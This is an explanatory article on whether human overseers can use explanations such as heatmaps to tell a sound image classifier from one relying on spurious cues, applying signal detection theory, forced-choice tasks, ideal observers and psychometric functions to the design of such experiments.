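# Can human overseers see the differences between AI models that explanations are meant to show?

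## What must happen for an overseer to see a difference between two models?

In explainable AI, an explanation is any display meant to show why a model gave an output or what the model relies on. Its audience is often an overseer, a person who must judge whether an AI system or its output is acceptable. Explanations help with that judgment only if the overseer can use them to tell a sound model from a faulty one. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how differences between stimuli become differences observers can report, studies how well people make such distinctions.

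*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two programs that label photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that works from statistics of small local patterns. On the label "horse" they scored 81.60% and 80.45% in average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one. The gap was not statistically significant, so an overseer with only the scores would have had no reason to prefer either program.

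Heatmaps are copies of a photograph in which color marks the pixels that contributed most to the label. For the neural network, the color fell on the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, it often fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset carry a source tag. Many of the other horse pictures come from show-jumping events, and in those the classifier used the hurdles. When the researchers cut the tag out of a picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labeled the car a horse.

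The tag is a spurious cue, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. Spurious cues matter because they tend to be missing outside the test set. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that boats sometimes sit on trailers, and that wolves and huskies appear where there is no snow. In medicine, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes pneumonia detectors that rely on metal tokens in the image instead of signs of disease. The problem extends beyond older classifiers to multimodal language models, for which *SpurLens* (2025) lists candidate cues such as grass for the ptarmigan and a bird feeder for the indigo bunting.

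Lapuschkin and colleagues had the whole dataset, knew how the heatmaps worked and could edit pictures to check a suspicion. An overseer may have none of these advantages and have to make a decision from a handful of heatmaps from each classifier. Whether the overseer can see a difference then depends partly on which pictures were chosen. If a fifth of horse pictures carry the tag, a random sample of five will include no tagged picture about a third of the time.

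### The kinds of explanation

Heatmaps of this sort are called attribution maps or saliency maps. They score each part of an input by how much it influences the output. Some methods compute the scores from the network's internal workings, while others hide parts of the picture and measure how much the output changes.

A feature visualization is an image, synthesized or selected from a collection, that shows what a unit or output of a network responds to. It describes the model in general, whereas an attribution map describes one decision. Concept scores measure how much a recognizable idea, such as "stripes" or "water", affects the model's decisions. A counterfactual image is a version of the input altered just enough to change the output; the sports car with the tag pasted on is a similar image made by hand. Written rationales give reasons in ordinary sentences, produced by either the model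 itself or a separate system. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, describes a common way of sorting such formats into visual, verbal and analytic (numbers and charts).

Any of these explanations can be wrong about the model. A rationale for the label "horse" might mention a mane and four legs when the computation depended on the tag. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from intelligibility, which is how well people understand the explanation. The rationale about the mane is intelligible even though it isn't faithful.

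An explanation can also be only partly faithful. LIME, a widely used attribution method, repeatedly hides random parts of an image and fits a linear model to the changes in the output. Its map shows the linear model's weights, so it is informative only where the linear model tracks the real one. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, checked this for several networks and found that the linear model captured roughly 43% to 60% of the variation in the outputs. They advise caution in reading the resulting maps, which seems right, since an overseer can't tell from the colors how well the linear model fits.

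### From a difference in the models to a decision

An explanation can lead an overseer to the better of two models only if several conditions hold, and each can fail while the others hold. The models must differ in what they rely on, their explanations must differ, and the displays that software renders from those explanations must differ too. The overseer must then see the difference, draw the right inference from it, and act on that inference.

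Sometimes the supposed difference between the models does not exist. One benchmark splits animal photographs into easy and hard sets by how accurately CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classifies them. The hard set is meant to expose reliance on familiar backgrounds, but *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that most of CLIP's errors on it came from confusing very similar classes. An overseer who compared two models on such a benchmark could look in the heatmaps for a background problem that neither model has.

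Two models can differ even when their explanations look the same. In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) trained a small network to recognize handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, and compared an early version that was 94% accurate with a final version that was 98% accurate. They used a standard method that breaks a network's internal activity into a few recurring concepts and illustrates each concept with the images that express it most strongly. The two versions yielded effectively the same grids of images. The versions differed on digits that the weaker one was less certain about, but the method selects only clear cases, so no overseer could have found the difference in these grids.

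Conversely, a large difference between two models' attribution maps is weak evidence of a difference worth acting on. Re Depaolini and Hasson took six networks that predict how authentic a computer-generated image looks to people and made attribution maps by masking patches of each image. For most pairs of networks, the maps were close to uncorrelated on average, even when the networks predicted about equally well. Part of that disagreement probably reflects real differences between the networks, since two of them tracked image quality and almost nothing specific to authenticity. But part may be noise from the masking method, a possibility the researchers raise.

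Rendering can erase a difference in the underlying numbers. For display, Re Depaolini and Hasson rescaled the masking scores to a fixed range from −1 to 1. This is ordinary practice and makes maps easier to read, but when software rescales each map separately, a model whose output collapses without the tag and a model whose output dips slightly can both show the same deep red in the corner. The drawing style can also erase differences. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) compares heatmaps with contour lines and with binary masks, which show every pixel as either important or not. Two attribution maps that differ only in how far their pixels exceed the cutoff produce the same mask.

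The overseer must also notice the difference, and people can miss differences that are present in an image's pixels. *Five dichotomies in the psychophysics of ensemble perception* (Solomon, 2020) shows an example in which a small striped patch, tilted by 4 degrees, sits between upright neighbors. The tilt can go unnoticed, particularly when the viewer isn't looking straight at the patch. How far this effect carries over to heatmaps is an open question.

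Lapuschkin and colleagues found something similar in their own neural network, the sound one in the horse comparison. It had learned to recognize airplanes partly from the padding at the image borders, which is mostly plain blue in airplane pictures. People inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes in the dataset and missed this, but an automated method that groups similar heatmaps revealed it. It is unknown whether the inspectors failed to see the color at the borders or saw it and didn't think it mattered.

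That second possibility is a failure of inference, and there is direct evidence that it happens. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested several kinds of visual explanation for image classifiers with nearly 1,000 participants. Participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. In a separate task, they saw four predictions for one image, each with its explanation, and chose the correct one about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants were judging predictions rather than models, so the figures do not transfer directly to telling a sound model from a faulty one. They do show that people can look at an explanation of an error and be convinced by it.

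Finally, an overseer may see a difference between two models and fail to act on it. Participants in *HIVE* also said they would rather use a model with explanations than one without, unless the one without was at least 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate. These were stated preferences that did not affect any real purchase or approval, but they suggest that the mere presence of an explanation can influence a decision, whatever the explanation shows.

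If each of the six conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 53% of the time. A wrong verdict does not show which condition failed. If a study reports only how often people chose the better model, readers cannot tell whether to improve the explanation method, the color scale or the training of the overseers.

### Four questions that studies often merge

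Asking narrower questions would help. *A Design Space of Vision Science Methods for Visualization Research* (Elliott, Nothelfer and colleagues, 2020) describes modern psychophysics as testing whether a viewer can detect a stimulus, identify it, or differentiate it from another. A test of explanations needs to separate similar abilities from one another and from whether overseers like the explanation.

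| Question | A task with the two horse classifiers | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are the displays discriminable? | Find the one map of three that comes from a different classifier | The odd map |
| Can people say which model is which? | Pick the set of maps that belongs to the classifier that uses the tag | The Fisher vector set |
| Can people say what is wrong? | Name the feature on which the faulty classifier relies | The source tag |
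| Do people like the display? | Rate how satisfying the maps are | None |

An overseer can easily do well on one of these and badly on the next. In Lapuschkin and colleagues' comparison, the Fisher vector maps are visibly coarser than the neural network's because the method spreads each score evenly over a patch of the image. An overseer could sort the maps perfectly by coarseness alone and have no idea that either classifier had a fault. Worse, an overseer who trusts sharp maps more than coarse ones would pick the right model here, but would pick the wrong one if the neural network had been the classifier that used the tag.

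Some experimenters have tested these questions separately. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) describes an earlier experiment in which participants used explanations to choose the better of two image classifiers. In a separate, smaller test, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier on biased data and tested whether participants could connect its errors to the wrong features. Kim and colleagues likewise used one task to measure how much people believe a prediction after seeing its explanation, and another to measure whether they can identify the correct prediction. They treat only the second as a measure of usefulness.

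Common practice is less strict. One scheme that Zhang and colleagues review divides the field's measures into the goodness of explanations, satisfaction with them, users' mental models, and performance. It has no separate category for whether people can tell one explanation from another.

### Telling things apart and saying how they look

The question about liking is of a different kind from the other three. Vision science has had terms for the difference since 1960, when G. S. Brindley published a book on the physiology of the retina and visual pathway. Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013) set out his reasoning in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*. Brindley's starting point, which he called a linking hypothesis, was that if two stimuli send physically indistinguishable signals from the sense organs to the brain, the observer's reports of them must also be indistinguishable.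 So if an observer can reliably tell two stimuli apart, the signals must have differed somewhere. We can conclude this without assuming anything about what either stimulus looks like to the observer.

Class A observations establish which stimuli people can and cannot discriminate. For example, people can detect a tiny misalignment, about 5 arcseconds, between two lines. Class B observations are all the rest, and in practice they concern appearance. For example, two perfectly aligned striped patches look misaligned when their stripes drift in opposite directions. Brindley argued that no equally clear hypothesis connects Class B reports to anything measurable in the signals, though he did not think them uninteresting.

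Sperling, in *Type 1 and Type 2 Experiments*, draws a similar but broader distinction that is more useful for judging studies of explanations. In a Type 1 experiment there is a correct answer, and the experimenter can reward it. In a Type 2 experiment the experimenter cannot define correctness. For example, an observer asked whether a red flash or a blue flash is brighter can only report how they look. Sperling also classes scales of preference, such as those for beverages or cars, as Type 2. In another of his examples, an optometrist asks which of two lenses is sharper. This is a Type 2 question, but a patient can quietly turn it into a Type 1 question by counting how many letters on the chart each lens makes readable.

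A satisfaction rating has no correct answer, so an overseer who gives a heatmap six points out of seven can't be mistaken, and no feedback could train anyone to rate it correctly. Equal ratings for two displays don't show that the displays look the same, since a person may see the difference clearly and like both. By Brindley's argument, a person who consistently rates two unlabeled displays differently must be able to tell them apart. But ratings can't establish more than that, so they don't show which display came from the sound model. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) found in *Beyond Satisfaction* that people rated empty explanations as satisfying as useful ones, although people given the useful ones did better on a later test.

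Morgan and colleagues argue that observers' response habits can bias results even when a task has a correct answer and forces a choice between two options. They describe an experiment in which observers judged whether a dot lay above or below the line between two others. When observers answered "up" whenever they were unsure, their results shifted toward "up" across the whole range, but their precision stayed the same. Likewise, an overseer who looks at one heatmap at a time and answers "faulty" whenever in doubt will catch more faulty models and reject more sound ones, without getting better at telling them apart. The percentage of correct answers therefore mixes sensitivity, which is how far apart the two kinds of case lie in the observer's evidence, with the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a fault.

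## How is the ability to see a difference separated from a habit of answering one way?

Signal detection theory measures sensitivity and the criterion as two separate numbers. It grew out of 1950s work on detecting signals in noisy communication channels, and psychologists soon adopted it for experiments on hearing and vision. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of someone on a foggy night who hears what may be footsteps, sees what may be an outline, and must decide whether a person is coming. The theory assumes that the observer combines all such clues into a single quantity, the strength of the evidence.

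An overseer with a set of heatmaps is in a similar position. Suppose the overseer checks many classifiers, some sound and some reliant on a spurious cue such as the source tag in the horse pictures. The maps from faulty classifiers give more evidence of a fault on average, but the amount varies because a faulty classifier may show little color on the tag in the pictures that happened to come up, a sound one may show a stray patch in the corner, and the overseer's attention drifts. Plotting the amount of evidence for each group would show two overlapping bell-shaped curves.

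The overseer sees only the evidence in the present case, not the curves, and reports a fault when that evidence exceeds the criterion. Reporting a fault in a faulty model is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a fault in a sound model is a false alarm, and passing a sound model is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of faulty models that the overseer reports as faulty, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound models that the overseer reports as faulty. The miss rate is therefore 1 − H, and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

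A lower criterion raises both H and F, and a higher one reduces both. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out that the only way to get more hits and fewer false alarms at once is to reduce the overlap between the curves. A measure of sensitivity therefore has to capture that overlap.

The function z does this by turning a share into a distance. On a standard bell curve, with its center at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, z(p) is the point that has a share p of the curve to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. If 84% of faulty models exceed the criterion, the center of their curve must lie one standard deviation above it. If 16% of sound models exceed it, the center of theirs must lie one standard deviation below. The two centers are then two standard deviations apart, and d′ is 2. In general:

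d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The second formula gives the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the two curves. A c of zero is neutral, a negative c means the overseer reports faults readily, and a positive c means the overseer is reluctant to report them. Conventions differ, so published values need checking. Landy measures the criterion from the center of the no-signal curve, and in his worked example (47 hits in 60 trials, 21 false alarms in 60) he gets 0.385, whereas the formula above gives −0.20. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, some researchers also leave out the minus sign.

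### Two overseers with the same sensitivity

Suppose one overseer flags 70% of faulty models and 40% of sound ones, while another flags 40% and 15%.

| | Ready to flag | Reluctant to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 70% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate, F | 40% | 15% |
| z(H) and z(F) | 0.52 and −0.25 | −0.25 and −1.04 |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| c | −0.14 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy if half the models are faulty | 65% | 62.5% |
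| Accuracy if 1 in 10 is faulty | 61% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy if 9 in 10 are faulty | 69% | 44.5% |

The two overseers are equally good at telling faulty models from sound ones, but their accuracy also depends on how common faults are. The first would score slightly higher in a balanced test and much higher where faults are common, while the second would score much higher where faults are rare. Someone who approved every model without looking would score 90% where faults are rare, which is higher than either overseer.

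When half the models are faulty, accuracy sets a lower limit on a single overseer's d′. A given d′ yields the most correct answers when c is zero, so d′ can't be below 2·z(accuracy). For the reluctant overseer's 62.5%, that limit is 0.64, a little under the true 0.78. The gap grows as the criterion becomes more extreme. An overseer with the same d′ and a c of 1.5 would flag 13% of faulty models and 3% of sound ones, and would be right only 55% of the time.

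The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov describe quality-control inspectors who detect fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because their criterion changes. Remedies for failing sensitivity would not help them. Stanislaw and Todorov also report that radiologists were disturbed in 1949 to learn that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. This was later explained partly by differences in their criteria. Radiologists were later told to go through all the images with a low criterion and then re-examine the positive ones with a high one.

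A criterion away from zero isn't a mistake in itself. Landy derives the best setting from how common the two kinds of case are and what each error costs. Measured from the midpoint, it is:

best c = (1/d′) · ln[(share sound / share faulty) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

If one model in ten is faulty and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best c for an overseer with a d′ of 0.78 is about 2.8, which means flagging fewer than 1% of the faulty models. With evidence this weak and faults this rare, looking at the explanations hardly helps. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best c returns to zero. Landy reports that people generally move their criterion in the right direction when the odds or the relative harm of the errors change, but not as far as they should. An explanation might also move an overseer's criterion, and researchers can distinguish that from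 a gain in sensitivity only if they record both H and F.

### Picking one display out of several

A two-way forced choice does away with the yes-or-no question. The overseer sees maps from a faulty model and maps from a sound one, and must say which model is faulty. Since one of them certainly is, the overseer can just pick the set with more evidence. The gap between the two amounts of evidence averages d′, and because both amounts vary, its standard deviation is √2 times that of either one. The overseer is right whenever the gap favors the faulty model. This makes the proportion correct, P, equal to Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a distance back into a share. Hence:

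d′ = √2 · z(P)

A score of 75% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95, and 52% corresponds to about 0.07, which is almost no sensitivity. Both overseers in the table above would score about 71%.

Forced choice can reveal sensitivity that a yes-or-no question misses. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) had people judge which arm of a cross was longer, and on one trial a red line appeared unexpectedly to one side. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. These people then had to say whether the line had been on the left or the right, and 63.6% answered correctly, a d′ of about 0.5. An overseer who reports seeing nothing odd in a heatmap may likewise have picked up something.

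But in forced choice, people often favor one of the two positions, as Landy notes, and this lowers their score. Suppose an overseer answers "right" on 90% of the trials where the faulty model is on the right and on 50% of those where it is on the left. That is 70% correct, which the formula converts to a d′ of 0.74. To allow for the habit, we can treat "right" as the yes answer and divide z(0.90) − z(0.50) by √2, which gives 0.91. Pallier's (2003) *R/dprime.R*, a set of functions for computing d′, uses this second method.

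The conversion also assumes that people compare the two amounts of evidence. Pritchett and Murray (2015), in *Classification images reveal decision variables and strategies in forced choice tasks*, tested this with about 10,000 trials per observer. The assumption held when a black and a white disk appeared one after the other. It held less well when observers looked for the brighter of two disks side by side. In that task, when the evidence was weak, the two amounts had to differ by more before observers chose reliably. The observers may also have been monitoring irrelevant parts of the display, which would explain this result. Heatmaps have many irrelevant parts, so they are probably closer to the second case.

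With four or eight options, the same percentage means something else. Guessing yields 25% or 12.5% instead of 50%, and the faulty model's evidence has to exceed that of every sound model on the screen. Each added sound model is another chance for a stray patch of color to win. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, calculate the proportion correct with M options as:

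P = ∫ φ(x − d′) · Φ(x)^(M−1) dx

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For each amount of evidence x that the faulty model might produce, the formula multiplies its likelihood by the chance that all M − 1 sound models fall below x, and then adds up the results. The equation has no simple solution for d′, so researchers use a table, of which these are some entries:

| Proportion correct | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options |
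|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.07 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 1.68 | 2.14 |

*Simple algorithms for M-alternative forced-choice calculations* (Smith, 1982) gives a formula for approximating d′ on a pocket calculator: d′ ≈ K · ln[(M − 1)P/(1 − P)], with K = 0.86 − 0.085 · ln(M − 1), where P is the proportion correct and M is the number of options, from 2 to 11. The HIVE participants chose among four predictions and scored about 40%. The table converts this to a d′ of about 0.52, equivalent to 64% in a two-way choice, so they performed less poorly than the raw score suggests. The conversion is rough because it assumes that the three wrong options are alike and independent of one another, and predictions for the same photograph are probably neither.

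Finding the odd map out of three needs another conversion. An overseer who knows what the faulty classifier's maps look like can pick the one with the most color on the tag, and with a d′ of 1 will succeed 63% of the time. An overseer who knows only that one map comes from a different classifier has to judge which two are most alike, and with the same d′ will succeed only about 42% of the time. Guessing gives 33%. A low score in an odd-one-out test is therefore weaker evidence of poor sensitivity than it looks.

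### Answering "same" or "different"

In a same-or-different task, the overseer sees two displays and says whether they came from the same model. The task is easy to explain to participants because they don't have to describe the difference, but a habit of answering one way can distort its results more than those of any other task.

A plausible account of how people do it is the differencing rule: compare the evidence from the two displays, and answer "different" when the gap, in either direction, exceeds some limit k. When the displays come from the same model, the gap averages zero but still varies, with a standard deviation of √2. When they come from different models, it averages d′ in one direction or the other. Counting "different" as the yes answer, the rates are:

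F = 2Φ(−k/√2)

H = Φ((d′ − k)/√2) + Φ((−d′ − k)/√2)

The first term in H covers gaps in the true direction, and the second covers the rare cases where noise reverses the gap and the reversed gap still exceeds the limit. To find d′ from data, a researcher calculates k from F and then searches for the d′ that gives the observed H.

An overseer with a d′ of 2 would be right 92% of the time in a two-way forced choice. The table shows how this overseer's answers change as k rises.

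| Limit k | Same pairs called "different" | Different pairs called "different" | Accuracy | d′ by the yes-or-no formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 78% | 65% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 16% | 50% | 67% | 1.01 |
| 3 | 3% | 24% | 60% | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 8% | 54% | 1.18 |

At a limit of 4, the overseer calls 92% of the differing pairs "same" and is barely more accurate than chance. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that this overseer could hardly tell the models' explanations apart. No choice of k would raise accuracy above about 68%. Putting the same rates into z(H) − z(F) also underestimates the overseer's sensitivity, giving roughly half of the true d′, as the last column shows.

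The limit beyond which people answer "different" moves easily. In *Deciphering human decision rules in motion discrimination*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2021) told five people to answer "same" only if they were absolutely certain that two sets of dots had moved in the same direction. They called 58% to 70% of the identical pairs "different". One person called 85% of the differing pairs "different", but also 65% of the identical ones. This person was right only 60% of the time, yet under the differencing rule these answers convert to a d′ of about 1.9, so a habit of answering "different" can also hide sensitivity.

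The conversion depends on the rule people follow. An overseer might instead classify each map separately, as reliant on the tag or not, and answer "different" when the two classifications differ. *d' for Same-different Paradigm*, part of the documentation for the statistics package psyphy, covers both rules. For the second row of the table above, classifying the maps separately would give a d′ of about 1.76 instead of 2. In their main experiment, with 54 people, Huang and colleagues found that the only rule that could account for the answers was a version of differencing that allows a different limit for each direction of the gap. Differencing also seems more likely for heatmaps when the pictures and models change from trial to trial, because the overseer then has no fixed categories for classifying a single map.

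### The best that any observer could do

A low d′ occurs either because the displays contain little information that distinguishes faulty models from sound ones, or because they contain plenty and the overseer misses it.

An ideal observer tells these apart. It is a calculation that takes each display, works out how probable that display would be from a faulty model and from a sound one, and answers according to the ratio of the two. No person or program can do better with the same displays, so the ideal observer's d′ measures how much the displays have to offer. Efficiency is the share of this that a person uses:

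efficiency = (human d′ / ideal d′)²

Because efficiency squares the ratio of the overseer's d′ to the ideal observer's, it behaves like a share of the information. Suppose an overseer receives 20 independent heatmaps, each supporting a d′ of 0.5. Combining n such maps multiplies d′ by √n, so the ideal observer reaches 2.24. An overseer who uses only five of the maps, but uses them perfectly, reaches 1.12. The efficiency is therefore 25%, the same as the share of maps used.

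If the ideal observer reaches a d′ of only 0.80 with the same heatmaps, the overseers with a d′ of 0.78 have an efficiency of 95%, and training them would achieve little. If the ideal observer reaches 4, their efficiency is about 4%, and they are missing nearly everything useful in the heatmaps. The matching concept grids from the two handwritten-digit networks are the extreme case, since even an ideal observer would have a d′ near zero.

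Calculating the ideal observer's performance requires knowing how often each kind of model would produce each possible display. Experimenters can control these frequencies for simple patterns on a gray screen, where Landy explains that the best strategy is to use a weighted sum of the light caught by each receptor in the eye. Nobody knows them for heatmaps of photographs. A program trained to sort the heatmaps can be used instead, but it may perform worse than the true ideal, which would make the calculated efficiency too high. The ideal observer must also be given the right task, because one that sorted the horse classifiers' maps by coarseness would have a high d′ without detecting any fault.

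### Where the formulas go wrong

The formula for d′ from yes-or-no answers assumes that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width and that the criterion stays the same. Both assumptions may fail when people judge explanations.

Faulty models probably vary more than sound ones, because some faults are obvious on a heatmap and others leave no mark. Suppose the curve for faulty models is twice as wide as the curve for sound ones, and its center is higher by one standard deviation of the sound curve. An overseer whose criterion is half that standard deviation above the center of the sound curve would appear to have a d′ of 0.75. Moving the criterion to two standard deviations above that center would raise the apparent d′ to 1.5, although the overseer would be no better at telling the models apart.

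A criterion that shifts from case to case has the opposite effect and lowers the measured d′. If the criterion varies as much as the evidence does, a true d′ of 0.78 is measured as 0.55. Landy cites experiments in which criteria did drift within a block of trials.

Stanislaw and Todorov stress that one hit rate and one false-alarm rate can't show whether the curves for sound and faulty models differ in width. Researchers can check this by asking overseers to rate each model from 1 (surely sound) to 6 (surely faulty). They count ratings of 2 or more as a yes, then ratings of 3 or more, and so on up to 6, which gives five pairs of H and F. Plotting H against F gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the evidence is bell-shaped, the curve becomes a straight line when both axes are converted to z. The slope of that line is the width of the sound curve divided by the width of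 the faulty one, so a slope of 1 supports using d′.

The area under the ROC curve measures sensitivity without assuming equal widths. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, and it equals the proportion of correct answers the observer would give in an unbiased two-way forced choice. In the example with unequal widths, it is 0.67 whichever criterion the overseer prefers. For same-or-different ratings, according to *An area theorem for the same-different experiment* (1999), the area instead equals the best accuracy an unbiased observer can achieve when judging each display separately, if people follow the differencing rule. For a d′ of 2, that is 0.73, well below the 0.92 the same observer would score in forced choice.

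Where a study has no ratings, some researchers turn to A′, which estimates the ROC area from a single pair of rates. When H is at least as large as F:

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

A′ is 0.73 for both of the overseers who flag at different rates, so by this measure, as by d′, they are equally sensitive. It also works when a rate is 0 or 1. But specialists dispute its merits, and it doesn't solve the problem of unequal widths. In the example above, it moves from 0.73 to 0.80 as the criterion rises, while the true area stays at 0.67. ROC curves are the better choice whenever ratings exist. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (Son and Bolton, 2025) uses A′ to score whether the stated reasons for a film recommendation are true of the film and of the user. That measures the explanation, and a person's ability to learn from it still needs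 a separate test.

A hit or false-alarm rate of 0 or 1 makes z infinite, so d′ can't be calculated without a correction. The correction that Stanislaw and Todorov call loglinear adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. With this correction, an overseer who flags all 10 faulty models and 2 of 10 sound ones has a d′ of 2.44. With 100 models of each kind and the same raw rates, the corrected d′ is 3.41. Very high values therefore depend partly on how many trials the researchers ran.

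Many studies publish only group rates, sometimes because individual rates can't be measured. Nartker and colleagues could surprise each person only once, so they treated the answers of thousands of people as if they came from a single observer. This pooling is sound only if the people have similar criteria and sensitivity. Averaging the rates of the two overseers in the first table gives 55% and 27.5%, which produce a d′ of 0.72 instead of 0.78. Two people who each have a d′ of 2, with criteria of −1 and 1, would look like one person with a d′ of 1.28. A sensitivity calculated from group rates is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

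## How should an experiment on telling two models apart be designed?

Suppose a researcher wants to know how heavily a classifier must rely on a spurious cue before overseers can see the problem in heatmaps. The researcher trains a series of classifiers to recognize animals, adding a cue, a white fence in the background, to some of the training pictures of horses. The first classifier's training set has no horse pictures with the fence, and each later classifier's set has more of them than the one before. The researcher makes every heatmap with the same attribution method and color scale.

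Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, built a similar series. They printed the number of the correct class in the bottom right corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training images. The share of marked images is only a rough guide to how much a classifier relies on the mark. Marking every image strongly affected accuracy on ordinary test images, but the effect nearly disappeared at lower shares. Measuring reliance directly is better, for example by pasting the fence into pictures without a horse and counting how often the label changes to "horse". If it changes in 30% of pictures for one classifier and never for another, their reliance differs by 30 percentage points.

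### Choosing the task

The table compares five tasks the researcher could use. For an overseer with a d′ of 1, the last two columns give the percentage of correct answers and the number of trials needed for an 80% chance of showing that the overseer isn't guessing.

| Task | What the overseer must know | Closest real situation | Correct | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: does this classifier have a fault? | What counts as a fault | Approving or rejecting one model | 69% | 50 |
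| Two-way forced choice: which of these two relies more on the background? | What kind of fault to look for | Choosing between two candidates | 76% | 30 |
| Same or different: do these maps come from one classifier? | Nothing about the fault | Checking whether an update changed a model | 56% | 570 |
| Matching to sample: which of these two is the classifier in the reference maps? | Nothing about the fault | Checking that a model is the approved one | 58% | 290 |
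| Odd one out: which of these three differs? | Nothing about the fault | Screening a batch of models | 42% (guessing gives 33%) | 250 |

These figures assume independent trials, a two-sided test at the 5% level and, in the yes-or-no and same-or-different tasks, the best possible criterion.

Food scientists face the same choice when they test whether tasters can tell two recipes apart. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, groups matching with the odd-one-out task because both require the taster to judge overall likeness rather than a specific quality such as sweetness. Both tasks are therefore less sensitive than forced choice, and this disadvantage grows as the difference between samples shrinks. An overseer with a d′ of 0.5 would score 64% in forced choice, and about 100 trials would be enough to show that this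 is better than chance. In a matching task, the same overseer would score 52%, and the researcher would need about 3,900 trials.

A forced-choice test that tells overseers to compare the backgrounds measures how visible a known fault is, but auditors rarely know which fault to look for. The yes-or-no task with an unnamed fault is closer to an audit, but a low score is hard to interpret, because overseers may have missed the color on the fence or seen it and not recognized it as a sign of a fault. Running both tasks helps to separate these explanations. The unnamed version should come first, or go to different people, because overseers who have been told about the fence will know where to look. Asking overseers what is wrong with the classifier also shows whether a correct "yes" was for the right reason.

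The habit of favoring one position lowers forced-choice scores, and Elliott and colleagues warn that seeing one option first can also change how people judge the next. Researchers should therefore randomize which classifier appears on the left, or first, and record the position chosen as well as whether the answer was correct.

### Varying the size of the difference

Researchers can learn little about other pairs of classifiers from a score for one pair, and they may learn nothing from a badly chosen pair. Huang and colleagues first ran their motion experiment with directions 4 degrees apart. Accuracy averaged 55%, and some participants were close to chance, so the researchers recruited 26 more people for a version with 8 degrees, where accuracy averaged 74%. Testing several differences from the start reduces the risk of relying on a badly chosen one.

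In the method of constant stimuli, researchers choose a handful of differences in advance and present them in random order. Elliott and colleagues note that this takes many trials but keeps people from predicting what comes next. A staircase takes fewer trials. It makes the next pair more alike after a correct answer and less alike after a wrong one, so most trials fall near the limit of what the person can see. Staircases are awkward for comparing models, however, because researchers can't train a new classifier between two trials and would need a finely graded series of classifiers ready before the experiment began.

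Plotting the share of correct answers against the size of the difference gives a psychometric function. Prins and Kingdom (2018), in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, write it as:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F(x)

Here x is the difference in reliance on the fence, ψ(x) is the probability of a correct answer, and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate γ is the value of ψ when there is no difference to see. It is 0.5 in a two-way forced choice. In a yes-or-no task, where ψ is the probability of answering "yes", γ is the false-alarm rate, which the researcher must estimate from trials with sound classifiers. The lapse rate λ covers wrong answers unrelated to the display, such as those from people who looked away or pressed the wrong key.

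A common choice for F is the Weibull function:

F(x) = 1 − exp[−(x/α)^β]

Changing α stretches the curve along the horizontal axis, and β controls its steepness. Suppose the best fit to the forced-choice answers has an α of 20 percentage points, a β of 1.5 and a λ of 0.02. The curve then predicts these scores:

| Difference in reliance (percentage points) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
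| Correct answers | 50% | 56% | 64% | 80% | 95% | 98% |

The just-noticeable difference is the value of x at which the curve crosses 75%. Here the curve reaches 75% when F equals 0.25/0.48, or about 0.52, which gives an x of 16.3. Overseers would therefore tell the two classifiers apart three times out of four when the fence changes the label about 16 percentage points more often for one than for the other.

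*Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) used this procedure to compare people with a computer model that judges which of two charts shows the stronger correlation. The 75% point is halfway between chance and perfect performance. The original experiment with people defined its thresholds differently, so the 2026 analysis refitted their answers before comparing them with the model's. Thresholds from different studies of explanations also need to be refitted to a common definition before they are compared.

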